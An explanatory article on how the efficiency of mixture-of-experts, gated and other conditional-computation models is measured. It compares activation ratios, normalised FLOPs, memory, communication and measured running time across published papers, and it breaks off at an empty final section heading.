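# Compute-efficiency claims for sparse and conditional-computation models: activation ratios and FLOPs counts against real cost

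## What are sparse and conditional-computation models, and what does it mean for one to be efficient?

A sparse or conditional-computation model is a neural network that runs only part of itself on each input. A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic steps, multiplying the input by stored numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted until the output is useful. A dense model uses all its weights on every input, whereas in conditional computation the weights used depend on the input. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) gives the example of a picture that seems to show a car, for which the network needs to compute only the units that detect vehicles. *Conditional Information Gain Trellis* (2024) distinguishes this from pruning, which removes weights once and leaves the same smaller network for every input.

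Networks with more weights, trained on more data, tend to perform better, but in a dense network the computation needed for training grows with both. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes this growth as roughly quadratic. If each input uses only a small part of the weights, developers can add weights without a proportional increase in computation.

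Developers usually express the saving either as an activation ratio, which is the share of the model that runs on an average input, or as a count of FLOPs (floating-point operations, each one addition or one multiplication) divided by the count for a dense model. Engineers also count multiply-accumulates, or MACs, which pair one multiplication with one addition and usually count as two FLOPs. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one MAC per weight, so the number of active weights is close to the number of MACs. Efficiency in the ordinary sense is broader and means producing equally good output with less time, memory, energy or money.

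### Attention and feed-forward layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a query, a key and a value, compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens, and adds up those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The work per token therefore grows with the amount of text before it. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so its work per token does not depend on the length of the text. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026) describes the keys and values as a short-term memory of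 the current text, and the feed-forward weights as the main part of a fixed memory learned during training.

The feed-forward layer in most recent models has three weight matrices. For an input vector x it computes

y = W₂ (A(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x)

W₁ and W₃ each expand the vector from D numbers to a larger number, H. The activation function A transforms each number separately, ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and W₂ shrinks the result back to D numbers. In one example from Lomeli and colleagues, D is 2,560 and H is 7,168, so each matrix holds 18.4 million weights. Processing one token then takes 55 million MACs, or 110 million FLOPs, in each block's feed-forward layer.

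Researchers look for savings in feed-forward layers because most of the arithmetic happens there. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) report that these layers account for over two-thirds of the parameters and over 80% of the FLOPs in larger models. Their share of the FLOPs falls as the text gets longer. In *Fast Forward* (2026), Llama models skipped half of the feed-forward layer while processing prompts. The speedup peaked at 1.45 times for prompts of roughly 2,000 to 8,000 tokens and shrank for longer ones, as attention took up a growing share of the FLOPs.

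With very long contexts, attention is the main source of computation, and the number of active parameters becomes a poor guide even to the FLOPs count. DeepSeek therefore redesigned attention for its 2026 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model activates more parameters per token than its predecessor, yet with a million tokens of context it needs 27% of the predecessor's FLOPs for each new token.

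### Ways to run less of a model

The most common design is the mixture of experts (MoE). It replaces one feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router computes a score for every expert, usually with a single small matrix, and picks the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by their scores (*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026). An MoE model's size can be given as its total parameters, which are all stored, or its active parameters, which process any one token.

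Without a correction, a router tends to favour the same few experts, which then get more training and are chosen still more often. Shazeer and colleagues countered this by adding penalty terms in training that encourage an even spread. In one of their models, the penalties reduced the busiest expert's load from 17.8 times the average to between 1.07 and 1.47 times. An uneven spread affects cost as well as quality, because the other chips have to wait for the one that hosts an overloaded expert.

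A gate is a learned switch that decides whether a unit, a block or a whole layer runs. SkipNet, an image-recognition design, uses gates to skip entire layers. Gates are hard to train because training nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and a switch that is either on or off gives no slope to follow. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) compared four ways of estimating the missing slope in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most of these models, are also much faster at arithmetic than at branching. For that reason, as Shazeer and colleagues observed in 2017, most earlier proposals had each gating decision switch a large chunk of the network on or off.

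Activation sparsity works at the finest grain, the single neuron. If the activation function is ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, many of the H numbers in A(W₁x) are exactly zero. Each zero makes the matching product with W₃x zero too, so a program can skip one row of W₃ and one column of W₂. The program still has to compute all of W₁x to find the zeros, so even a layer with almost nothing but zeros keeps a third of its arithmetic. A router, by contrast, chooses experts using a tiny fraction of the arithmetic the experts need. Most current models use SiLU, a smoother function that produces no exact zeros, so researchers who want this saving generally have to retrain the model or round small values to zero.

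### From 2013 to the present

Yoshua Bengio proposed conditional computation as a way to build larger networks in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013). He pointed to decision trees, which discard more of their parameters at every branch and so can reach an answer in time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. His paper with Léonard and Courville tried the idea at small scale the same year. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues at Google made it work at large scale by inserting mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers with up to 137 billion parameters into LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers in language processing. Their models beat the best published results in language modelling and translation. Developers have since used MoE layers in transformers in place of feed-forward layers.

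A current example is A.X K2, a language model from a South Korean government programme. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters, a ratio of 4.8%. Each MoE layer has one shared expert that always runs and 256 others, from which the router picks eight per token. Every expert has an inner width of 2,048, so the nine that run have a combined width of 18,432, the same as the model's dense feed-forward layers. An MoE layer therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense layer, but the machine has to store more than 28 times as many weights for it.

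### What running a model costs

FLOPs are the easiest measure of compute to report because anyone can calculate them from a model's design without running it. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, consider this the measure's main appeal because it allows comparison across hardware. They also note that FLOPs leave out factors such as memory access time and communication overhead.

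The memory capacity a model needs is the number of bytes a machine must hold to run it. A.X K2's weights fill 688 gigabytes at one byte each. AMD's MI300X, a GPU with a large memory, has 192 gigabytes, so the weights alone need four of them.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its main memory per second. The arithmetic cannot start until the weights arrive, and on many workloads the chip spends longer reading than calculating.

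When a model spans several chips, communication between them also takes time. In an MoE model, a token's vector may have to travel to the chip that holds its expert, and the result has to travel back. Shazeer and colleagues noted that the combined arithmetic speed of a GPU cluster can be thousands of times its network bandwidth. They addressed this by making the experts wide, so that each does more arithmetic for every number sent over the network.

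Time can be measured as latency or throughput. Latency is how long one request or one token takes, which matters to a person waiting for an answer. Throughput is how many tokens a machine produces per second, which matters to whoever pays for the machine. Energy use depends on how much power the hardware draws and for how long, and both arithmetic and moving data use energy. *MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calculates cost per token by adding the price of the hardware to the cost of electricity over its working life, then dividing by the number of tokens it produces in that time.

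The hardware for running a model can become cheaper while the time per token rises, even though the model stays the same. Jiang and colleagues ran one MoE model on two serving systems, one of which, MoE-Infinity, moves experts out of GPU memory into cheaper storage. Compared with the other system, MoE-Infinity cut the purchase cost of the hardware by nearly 60% but raised the time per token from 0.058 to 0.15 seconds. Accuracy and the activation ratio were the same on both systems.

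### Training, reading the prompt and generating the answer

Training a model and using it put different demands on hardware. In training, the computer runs a batch of text forward through the model, runs the errors backward to work out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. For a dense model, this takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. The computer also has to keep intermediate results in memory between the two passes. Arithmetic generally limits training speed, according to *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026), because developers can arrange for communication to overlap with it.

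Running a trained model, called inference, has two phases. In prompt processing (or prefill), the whole input is available at the start, so the machine can process all its tokens through a layer together. In generation (or decoding), each new token depends on the one before it, so the machine must run the model once for each output token. To avoid recomputing attention's keys and values at each step, the machine stores them for all earlier tokens in the KV cache. This cache grows with the conversation, and the machine must read it again for each new token.

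Batching is the main way to reduce the machine time needed per generated token. For illustration, a dense model might have 33 billion one-byte weights and run on a machine that can read 3 trillion bytes and execute 1,000 trillion FLOPs per second. To produce one token, the machine takes 11 milliseconds to read the weights and less than 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. If it serves 100 users together, it still reads the weights only once, while the arithmetic grows to about 7 milliseconds and can overlap with the reading. Throughput rises a hundredfold and nobody waits noticeably longer. Batching does not save KV cache reads in the same way, because each user has a separate cache. MoE models gain less from batching, because the tokens in a batch use different experts and each expert's weights serve fewer of them.

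### What falls to 5%?

A model that uses 5% of its weights per token does 5% as much arithmetic multiplying tokens by weights as a dense model with the same total number of weights. It also reads 5% as many weights, but only when a token is processed alone. Its weights take up just as much memory because, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes, the full set of parameters still has to reside there. The KV cache is no smaller either, and comparing queries with stored keys takes arithmetic that counts of active parameters leave out because it involves no weights. Communication usually increases.

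Sparse models save less time and money than their operation counts suggest, and the 2017 experiments give an early measurement of the gap. The least compute-intensive MoE model that Shazeer and colleagues trained needed 8.9 million MACs per token, or 6% of the 151 million needed by the best published dense model. It also predicted text slightly better after the same number of passes through the data, so the savings did not come from lower quality. Training it took 240 GPU-hours (15 hours on 16 GPUs), or 13% of the dense model's 1,888 (59 hours on 32 GPUs of the same type).

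Part of the gap arises because the 6% leaves out the backward pass and the final layer that turns vectors into word probabilities. With these included, the MoE model uses about 9% as many FLOPs as the dense one. The rest comes from hardware speed. In the paper's measurements, each GPU executed 0.74 trillion FLOPs per second on the MoE model and 1.09 trillion on the dense one. The MoE model still reduced GPU time nearly eightfold, about half the saving that the 6% figure alone would suggest.

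## How are activation ratios and normalised FLOPs computed?

Authors differ in which parts of a model they count, so one model can have several correct activation ratios. Normalised FLOPs are a model's FLOPs divided by those of a dense baseline, so they depend on which operations the author counts and which baseline they pick.

### Experts and parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). Dividing the number chosen by the number available gives 3.1%.

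This ratio ignores shared experts, which run for every token. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, include them. Their team develops the Ling models at the Chinese company Ant Group, and they define the activation ratio as

A = (Eₐ + Eₛ) / (E + Eₛ)

where E is the number of experts the router can choose from, Eₐ the number it chooses and Eₛ the number of shared experts. The formula assumes that all experts are the same size. DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert, so its ratio becomes 9/257, or 3.5%.

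Other authors divide active parameters by total parameters. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active and 671 billion total, which makes 5.5%.

| What the ratio counts | Formula | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts the router chooses | Eₐ / E | 8 / 256 = 3.1% |
| All experts, including shared ones | (Eₐ + Eₛ) / (E + Eₛ) | 9 / 257 = 3.5% |
| Parameters | active / total | 37bn / 671bn = 5.5% |

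The parameter ratio is the highest because the attention layers, a few dense feed-forward layers and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back lie outside the experts. If 3.5% of the expert weights and all the remaining weights add up to 37 billion, the experts hold about 657 billion weights and the rest of the model about 14 billion. The rest of the model therefore makes up 2% of the stored weights but 38% of the weights used for each token.

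The activation ratio can fall without any reduction in arithmetic. If DeepSeek-V3 had 512 experts to choose from and still used eight, the share of experts used would halve to 1.6% and the share of parameters used would fall to about 2.8%, but each token would still pass through 37 billion weights. To study how the extra stored weights affect quality, Tian and colleagues kept the number and size of the chosen experts fixed and varied the number available from 2 to 256. The activation ratio ran from 100% down to 0.8% while the FLOPs per token stayed the same. They fitted a scaling law to the results.

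The convention can vary even within one paper. For a layer that uses 4 of 64 experts plus a shared one, Tian and colleagues print 7.8%, which is 5/64, but their formula gives 5/65, or 7.7%. That difference hardly matters, but their lowest ratio, 0.8%, matches 2 of 256 experts with the shared expert left out. With the shared expert included, the formula gives 3/257, or 1.2%, about 1.5 times as high. A single shared expert changes the ratio more in sparser models.

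Notation also varies, especially the letter s. In Tian and colleagues' paper, capital S is the sharing ratio, the number of shared experts divided by the number of all active experts. In the DeepSeek-V3 report, lowercase s is the router's score for an expert. In work on sparse activations and weights, s usually means the share that is zero. Some papers use the inverse of the activation ratio, a reduction factor. For example, *Assembly of Experts* describes DeepSeek-V3's active parameters as one eighteenth of the model.

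If A is the share that runs and s is the share that does not, then A = 1 − s and the factor is 1/A. DeepSeek-V3 runs 8 of 256 experts, so A is 3.1%, s is 96.9% and the factor is 32. When s is high, a small change in it can mean a large change in A, as when a rise in s from 96% to 98% halves A.

### Gates

With gates, the number of active units changes from one input to the next, so the activation ratio is an average over a set of inputs. Choi (2025), in *DynamicGate-MLP*, defines it for networks of fully connected layers, in which every unit reads every output of the layer before. A gate network reads the previous layer's output and gives each unit a score z, which becomes a probability:

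p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/τ))

The temperature τ sets how sharply p rises from 0 to 1 as the score increases. A hard gate g equals 1 if p is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by its gate, so a unit with g = 0 contributes nothing.

Averaging p and averaging g can give very different ratios. With a threshold of 0.5, a layer whose gates all have p = 0.6 has an average probability of 60% but runs every unit, and a layer whose gates all have p = 0.4 runs none. Training penalises the average of p because p changes smoothly with the weights and g does not. The work a program could skip when the model is used depends on the average of g, so Choi reports the two averages separately.

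Choi combines the layers in two ways. Write αₗ for the average gate opening in layer l and nₗ for the number of units in it. The Compute Proxy is the plain average of αₗ over the gated layers, so a small layer counts as much as a large one. The relative MAC metric, RelMAC, weights each layer by the number of weights leading into it:

RelMAC = Σ αₗ nₗ₋₁ nₗ / Σ nₗ₋₁ nₗ

On CIFAR-10, the gates opened 93.9% of the units in the first layer and 28.9% in the second, a plain average of 61%, but Choi reports relative FLOPs of 0.843. These figures are consistent if the first layer accounts for about 85% of the ungated network's FLOPs, since 0.852 × 0.939 + 0.148 × 0.289 = 0.843. This is plausible because the first layer reads all 3,072 numbers of the image, while the second reads only the first layer's outputs. The plain average suggests a 39% reduction in FLOPs, but the actual reduction was 16% because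 the gates closed mostly in the second layer, where there was less work to skip.

The results for Speech Commands, a test of recognising spoken words in one-second clips, do not fit the formula. The gates opened 92.4% of the first layer and 82.0% of the second, but Choi reports a RelMAC of 0.989. A weighted average of 0.924 and 0.820 cannot exceed 0.924, so Choi must have calculated 0.989 by a different rule.

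The operation counts point to the rule. Choi gives 973,824 MACs for the ungated network and 963,287 for the gated one. The first number is exactly what a network with 1,640 inputs, layers of 512 and 256 units, and 12 outputs would need:

1,640 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 12 = 973,824

The paper does not state these widths, and its two descriptions of the input imply other sizes, so they are an inference. The second number also fits, to within rounding, if the first matrix counts in full and each gate saves work only in the matrix after it:

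1,640 × 512 + 0.924 × 512 × 256 + 0.820 × 256 × 12 ≈ 963,300

Under this rule the program computes every unit in the first layer and uses the zeros only in the next step. The first matrix holds 86% of the MACs, so the saving is 1.1%. Choi's formula counts the weights leading into each closed unit as saved, which gives normalised FLOPs of about 0.91. Counting the weights on both sides of each closed unit as saved gives about 0.90. The same gate openings therefore give a counted saving of 1% to 10%, depending on the rule.

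Choi also tested gates together with RigL, a training method that keeps only a fixed share of a network's connections and periodically changes which ones. On a data set of gene activity in blood cells, RigL alone left 25% of the MACs and the gates alone left 39%. In principle these shares multiply, so using both would leave about 10%, but the network with both used 22%. Ratios measured in separate experiments cannot simply be multiplied, because a network with fewer connections may need to keep more of its units open.

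All of these networks are very small. The MNIST network (handwritten digits) has about 200,000 parameters, and the Tiny ImageNet network (photographs in 200 categories) has 3.2 million. The Tiny ImageNet network has the largest FLOPs saving on images, at 80%, but it classifies only 3% of images correctly with or without gates.

The parameter counts suggest that some of these gates do not respond to the input. Gating adds 1,040 parameters to the MNIST network, one for each of its 784 inputs and 256 hidden units, and 256 parameters to the Tiny ImageNet network, one for each hidden unit. Choi's static gates also need one parameter per unit, because they learn one value per unit and use it for every input. A gate network that takes the whole previous layer as input would need far more. If the gates in these two networks are static, their savings come from pruning and not from conditional computation.

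### From a ratio to a share of the FLOPs

A low activation ratio applies only to the part of the model that can be switched off. If that part accounts for a share r of the FLOPs when everything runs, and a share A of it runs on average, the relative FLOPs are

1 − r (1 − A)

With r = 60% and A = 5%, the model still needs 43% of the FLOPs. Even if A were zero, 40% would remain.

*HyperRouter* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2023) reports FLOPs counts for a four-layer language model with each feed-forward layer split into 16 experts. The table shows the counts for different numbers of experts per token, along with the model's quality on a test of Wikipedia text. Quality is in bits per character, the average number of bits the model needs to encode the next character, so lower is better.

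| Experts used per token | Share of experts | FLOPs (tens of billions) | Share of FLOPs | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 6% | 3.47 | 45% | 1.48 |
| 2 of 16 | 13% | 4.00 | 52% | 1.25 |
| 4 of 16 | 25% | 4.54 | 59% | 1.19 |
| 8 of 16 | 50% | 5.61 | 73% | 1.17 |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 7.66 | 100% | 1.16 |

Using one expert instead of 16 cuts the share of experts used to 6%, but cuts FLOPs only to 45% of the full model's. Do and colleagues explain that routing applies only to the feed-forward layers, while attention and the other operations stay the same. The 45% may be slightly too low. Between two and eight experts, each added expert adds about 0.27 FLOPs in the table's units. Extending that line to zero experts gives 3.47, which is the figure the table lists for one expert. The same line gives 3.73 for one expert, or 49% of the full model.

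Quality also falls with fewer experts. The version with one expert predicts text clearly worse than the full model, so the 45% saving is not a comparison of equally good models. With eight experts, quality is almost the same as with 16, and the saving is 27%.

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, estimated how much computation gates could save in GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model with 24 layers. Each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Balogh found that a single matrix can often approximate the whole layer, and trained a gate for each of 23 layers to choose between the single matrix and the full layer at every position in the text. On average, the gates chose the single matrix at 39.9% of positions.

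Balogh calculated the effect on FLOPs from the size of each computation. For vectors of width d, the full feed-forward layer takes about 8d² MACs and the single matrix takes d², so each switch saves seven eighths of the layer's arithmetic. Since 39.9% × 7/8 is about 35%, the feed-forward layers need 35% fewer FLOPs. These layers account for about 60% of the model's total, so the overall saving is about 21%.

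This 21% is calculated, not timed. It also assumes that all 23 gates work at once, whereas Balogh tested the quality loss one layer at a time. In those tests, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, usually rose by less than 1%. The gates add only 104,659 parameters, or 0.03% of the model, but each gated layer also has to store its single matrix. These 23 matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 weights add about 24 million parameters, or 7%, so the model takes up more memory even though it does less arithmetic.

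### The cost of deciding what to run

Activation ratios leave out the arithmetic done by the router or gate. For most MoE models this makes little difference. A.X K2's router, for example, chooses among 256 experts and needs 256 MACs for each number in a token's vector. If the experts have the usual three matrices, the nine that run need 9 × 3 × 2,048, or about 55,000 MACs per number, so the router adds less than 0.5% to the experts' work.

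Gates that control single units are harder to compute efficiently. RelMAC leaves out the gate network's MACs. If that network were one matrix with a score for each unit, it would take nₗ₋₁ × nₗ MACs, as many as the layer it controls, so the gated layer would need at least as many MACs as the ungated one however many units it skipped. To save computation, a gate has to be much smaller than the layer or make one decision for a large block. In the one experiment where Choi measured running time, the gated network was slower than the ungated one, although it needed 61% fewer MACs by Choi's count.

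In *When to Think Fast and Slow?*, Zheng and Shani (2026) worked out when a gate saves more computation than it uses. Their model, AMOR, adds three attention blocks to a recurrent language model. The recurrent model condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size state, so it does the same amount of work for every token. The attention blocks can access the earlier text directly, but they need more computation as the text grows. A gate in each block allows attention only for tokens where the model is uncertain about what comes next.

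The gate measures this uncertainty by running the model's output layer, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability. It then calculates the entropy of those probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. For vectors of width D, running the output layer takes 2VD FLOPs. Skipping attention saves 4DL FLOPs, where L is the number of tokens the model would have looked back over. If the gate opens for a share f of tokens, it saves more than it costs when

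(1 − f) × 4DL > 2VD, or L > V / (2(1 − f))

The width D cancels out, so the break-even sequence length depends only on the vocabulary size and the share of open gates, f. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and f = 0.4, the gate breaks even at 106,880 tokens. Zheng and Shani trained their models on sequences of 3,072 tokens. At that length, skipping attention for one token saves at most 25 million FLOPs, while each gate decision takes 525 million.

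The 1.5-billion-parameter recurrent model needs a total of 2.60 billion FLOPs per token without attention and 4.35 billion with AMOR's three gated blocks. A comparable model that replaces three recurrent layers with attention for every token needs 2.67 billion. AMOR's activation ratio of about 40% suggests that it saves most of the computation for attention, but at this length its gates use far more FLOPs than the attention they avoid.

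Zheng and Shani then replaced the output layer in each gate with a small network that learns to predict the entropy. This network takes 2.1 million FLOPs, 1/250 as many as the output layer, and changed the average test scores by at most 0.13 points at this model size. By the same formula, this gate breaks even at about 430 tokens. The total falls to 2.78 billion FLOPs per token, still slightly more than the model with ungated attention uses at 3,072 tokens. This is partly because AMOR adds its blocks to a complete recurrent model instead of replacing layers.

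The break-even point also depends on the text. On web pages like those used in training, the gates opened for 37–43% of tokens. On books they opened for 64–69%, and on computer code for 97–99%. At 98%, even the low-compute gate saves arithmetic only on texts longer than about 12,800 tokens. An activation ratio measured on one kind of text can therefore be far too low for another. This is less of a problem for an MoE model whose router always picks the same number of experts, because its ratio is fixed by design.

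When a gate is closed and a token skips attention, AMOR still computes and stores that token's key and value, because later tokens may need to attend to it. The KV cache is the same size whether the gates open or not.

### Which operations and which baseline

Authors also make different choices about what belongs in the total. Tian and colleagues count the FLOPs of one forward pass per token, leave out the table that turns tokens into vectors, and include only the experts that run. They call this number M and calculate the compute for training as

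C = M × D

where D is the number of training tokens. This leaves out the backward pass, so a budget of 10²² FLOPs in their paper corresponds to about 3 × 10²² with that pass included. The difference largely cancels when they divide the total for a dense model by that for an MoE model, since both leave out the same step. It matters when a reader compares their totals with those of other papers.

The choice of baseline can change the result more than any of these details. Tian and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion run for each token. It performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters. If parameter counts stand in for FLOPs, DeepSeekMoE needs 17.5% as much arithmetic as it would with all its experts switched on, 40% as much as the 7-billion-parameter dense model, and 100% as much as a dense model with 2.8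 billion parameters.

The 17.5% reflects how much of the model the router leaves idle. It does not measure a saving available to developers, because they would not need to train a 16-billion-parameter dense model to reach this level of quality. The 40% comes from comparison with an actual dense model of matched quality, so authors cannot calculate it from the design alone.

The review *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DeepSeek-V3's efficiency as similar to that of a dense model of the same active size, with 30–40 billion parameters. The similarity holds for the arithmetic of multiplying tokens by weights but not for memory, since the machine still stores all 671 billion weights.

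## How well do FLOPs predict running time, even without sparsity?

Dividing a model's FLOPs by a chip's peak arithmetic rate gives the shortest time the chip could take to run it. Real runs take longer, and how much longer depends on the kind of operations, the size of the inputs and the software. Two dense models with the same FLOPs can therefore take very different times on the same chip. Normalised FLOPs measure a saving in time only if the model and its baseline run at about the same number of FLOPs per second.

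### Arithmetic time and memory time

When a chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, the slower of the two sets the time:

time = max (FLOPs / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), slides from a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, presents it as a deliberate trade of accuracy for intuition that applies across machines.

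*Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (Busemann, Töniges and Atzmueller, 2026) reports that the RTX A4000, a workstation GPU, can execute at most 76.7 trillion FLOPs per second on 16-bit matrix multiplications and move at most 448 billion bytes per second to or from memory, a ratio of 171 FLOPs per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a matrix multiplication that does fewer FLOPs than that for each byte it moves.

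Suppose two matrix multiplications on this GPU each take 10 billion FLOPs, or 0.13 milliseconds of arithmetic. The first moves 20 million bytes, which takes 0.04 milliseconds, so it finishes in 0.13 milliseconds. The second moves 200 million bytes, which takes 0.45 milliseconds, so it takes 3.4 times as long as the first. Halving the FLOPs of both without changing the bytes would halve the first's running time but not change the second's.

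*KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out that the same operation can be limited by memory on one GPU and by arithmetic on another, because the number of FLOPs per byte at which the limit switches differs between chips. FLOPs per byte also vary between operations in the same model. According to *GPU-Accelerated Optimization of Transformer-Based Neural Networks for Real-Time Inference* (2026), the matrix multiplications in a transformer do at least 45 FLOPs per byte, while softmax (which turns scores into weights that add up to one) and layer normalisation (which rescales a vector) do only 2 to 4.

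Busemann and colleagues timed the decoder of FastInst, a model that outlines the objects in an image, on Full HD pictures. They found that the additions, normalisations and other small steps between the matrix multiplications made up about 4% of the FLOPs but took 53% of the time, because they moved 61% of the bytes.

They then merged neighbouring image positions before the decoder, so that each step had less data to move, and added two convolutions afterwards to recover the lost detail. One version needed 2.57 times as many decoder FLOPs as the original but ran the decoder 1.74 times as fast on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with low memory bandwidth. In a second model, a published design that cut the decoder's FLOPs by 32% made it 13% slower.

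### Layers with equal FLOPs

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. If the image has W × H positions, the layer has C₁ input and C₂ output channels, and its window (the kernel) covers K × K positions, then

FLOPs = 2 × K² × C₁ × C₂ × W × H

Layers with many different shapes can have the same FLOPs count. Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla (2021), in *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations*, timed four layers with K = 1 and 328 million FLOPs each on a Quadro T2000 laptop GPU. The last column below gives each layer's time divided by its number of weights.

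| Image positions | Weights (millions) | Time (ms) | Time per million weights (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163.8 | 6.39 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 3.22 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 1.63 | 0.040 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

The slowest layer took 14 times as long as the fastest. Asperti and colleagues attribute this to parallel execution, since a GPU can process many image positions at once more easily than many channels. Memory traffic explains the times of these four layers at least as well. The times are almost proportional to the number of weights, and they correspond to reading about 100 GB per second if each weight takes four bytes. The arithmetic alone would take only about 0.09 milliseconds at the GPU's peak rate.

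To correct for the effect, they multiplied the FLOPs by a factor

α = ((c + β(S − c)) / S)^γ

where S is the number of image positions, c is a constant that equals 1 when K = 1, and β and γ come from fitting the formula to measured times. With one position and K = 1, α is 1 and the FLOPs count stands. Their fit for K = 1 gave β = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, so each further position adds only about 2% as much time as the first.

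Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated the study on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU with 16 times as many cores. Three of their experiments kept the FLOPs constant while the shape changed:

- With more image positions and fewer channels, layers ran faster, as in 2021.
- With larger kernels and smaller images, time rose roughly with the square of K. The layers with 150 channels broke the pattern. Once K passed 19, their time dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds, below that of layers with 100 channels and less than half the FLOPs.
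- With larger kernels and fewer channels, the 2021 times had been nearly flat. On the newer GPU, layers with more FLOPs sometimes finished before layers with fewer.

Four other experiments increased one dimension at a time, so the FLOPs rose in proportion, but time often rose in jumps. When the image grew wider, the largest jumps came at widths of 164, 246, 328 and 492. When the number of output channels grew, layers where that number was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than the others. For small images and K = 1, increasing the number of input channels from 1 to 1,000 caused almost no change in time. Barba Roque and Cruz suspect that the jumps occur when the data outgrow the GPU's cache or when NVIDIA's software switches to a different convolution algorithm, but they did not test either explanation. Asperti and colleagues had timed at most 32 sizes per experiment, too few to show whether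 the older GPU behaved the same way.

The correction formula mostly failed on the new hardware. The refitted formula came within about 5% of the measured time in the first constant-FLOPs experiment, but it underestimated the time by about half when the image grew wider and by more in some other tests. It has no term for the number of channels, which had a large effect on the RTX 4090. The fitted γ was above 1, outside the range the original definition allows.

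The replication may account for part of the failure. Asperti and colleagues did not publish their timing code or the data behind their fit, and their prediction code contains an unexplained multiplier of 0.0375. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess at the missing steps, so they could not separate the effect of the GPU from the effect of the set-up.

### The cost of starting an operation

Before a GPU can run an operation, the computer's main processor has to launch it, which takes about as long for a small operation as for a large one. In *The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), the language model BERT took 13.6 milliseconds to process one text of 128 tokens in PyTorch, the software most researchers use. It took 13.4 milliseconds to process four such texts or one text four times as long, and a model twice as wide also took 13.4 milliseconds for one text. The GPU finished its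 work faster than the processor could launch more, so the time depended on the number of operations and hardly at all on the FLOPs.

When launching operations takes up much of the running time, a design that saves FLOPs by adding operations can be slower. Funnel Transformer needs 42% fewer MACs than BERT because it shortens the sequence as it goes, but the shortening layers are extra operations, and Fernandez and colleagues found it slower than BERT at inference. In training, where batches are large, it is 33% faster. Compiling the model into fewer, larger operations reduces the launch time, though in their tests compiling made little difference for batches above 16.

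FLOPs predict running time less well on faster chips, because the arithmetic takes less time while launching GPU kernels takes as long as before. BERT processed a single text more slowly on an A100 than on the older V100, although the A100's peak arithmetic rate is 2.75 times as high.

### Comparing whole models

Differences like these can reverse the ranking of two models. Later papers cite *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) for the general argument. It compares parameter count, FLOPs, and speed (throughput or time per image) as measures of efficiency.

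Dehghani and colleagues' clearest case uses published results on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks, were among the most accurate models for a given number of FLOPs or parameters. Swin Transformers were the most accurate for a given throughput on a V100 GPU. A developer who chose by FLOPs would pick an EfficientNet, which would run slower than a Swin Transformer of the same accuracy. Dehghani and colleagues note that EfficientNet's designers had used an automated search that optimised for FLOPs.

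They also show how limits on parallel execution affect running time. A chip has to run layers one after another but can do much of the arithmetic within a layer at the same time. They compared a 48-layer image model with a shallower, wider one that had about the same FLOPs and parameters. The deep model looked clearly better by either count, but its advantage disappeared when they measured time per image.

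Measured speed also has weaknesses, because it depends on the hardware, the software and the programmer's skill. Dehghani and colleagues also found that most cost measures agree within a single model family. They report four versions of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Larger patches mean fewer tokens, and as patch size increased, the FLOPs fell from 78.5 billion to 0.93 billion, a factor of 84. The time per image fell from 7.17 to 0.11 milliseconds, a factor of 65. The time per FLOP varied by no more than a factor of 1.6 across the four versions. The number of parameters did not predict speed, since it rose by 10% as the models got faster.

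### When matched FLOPs give matched time

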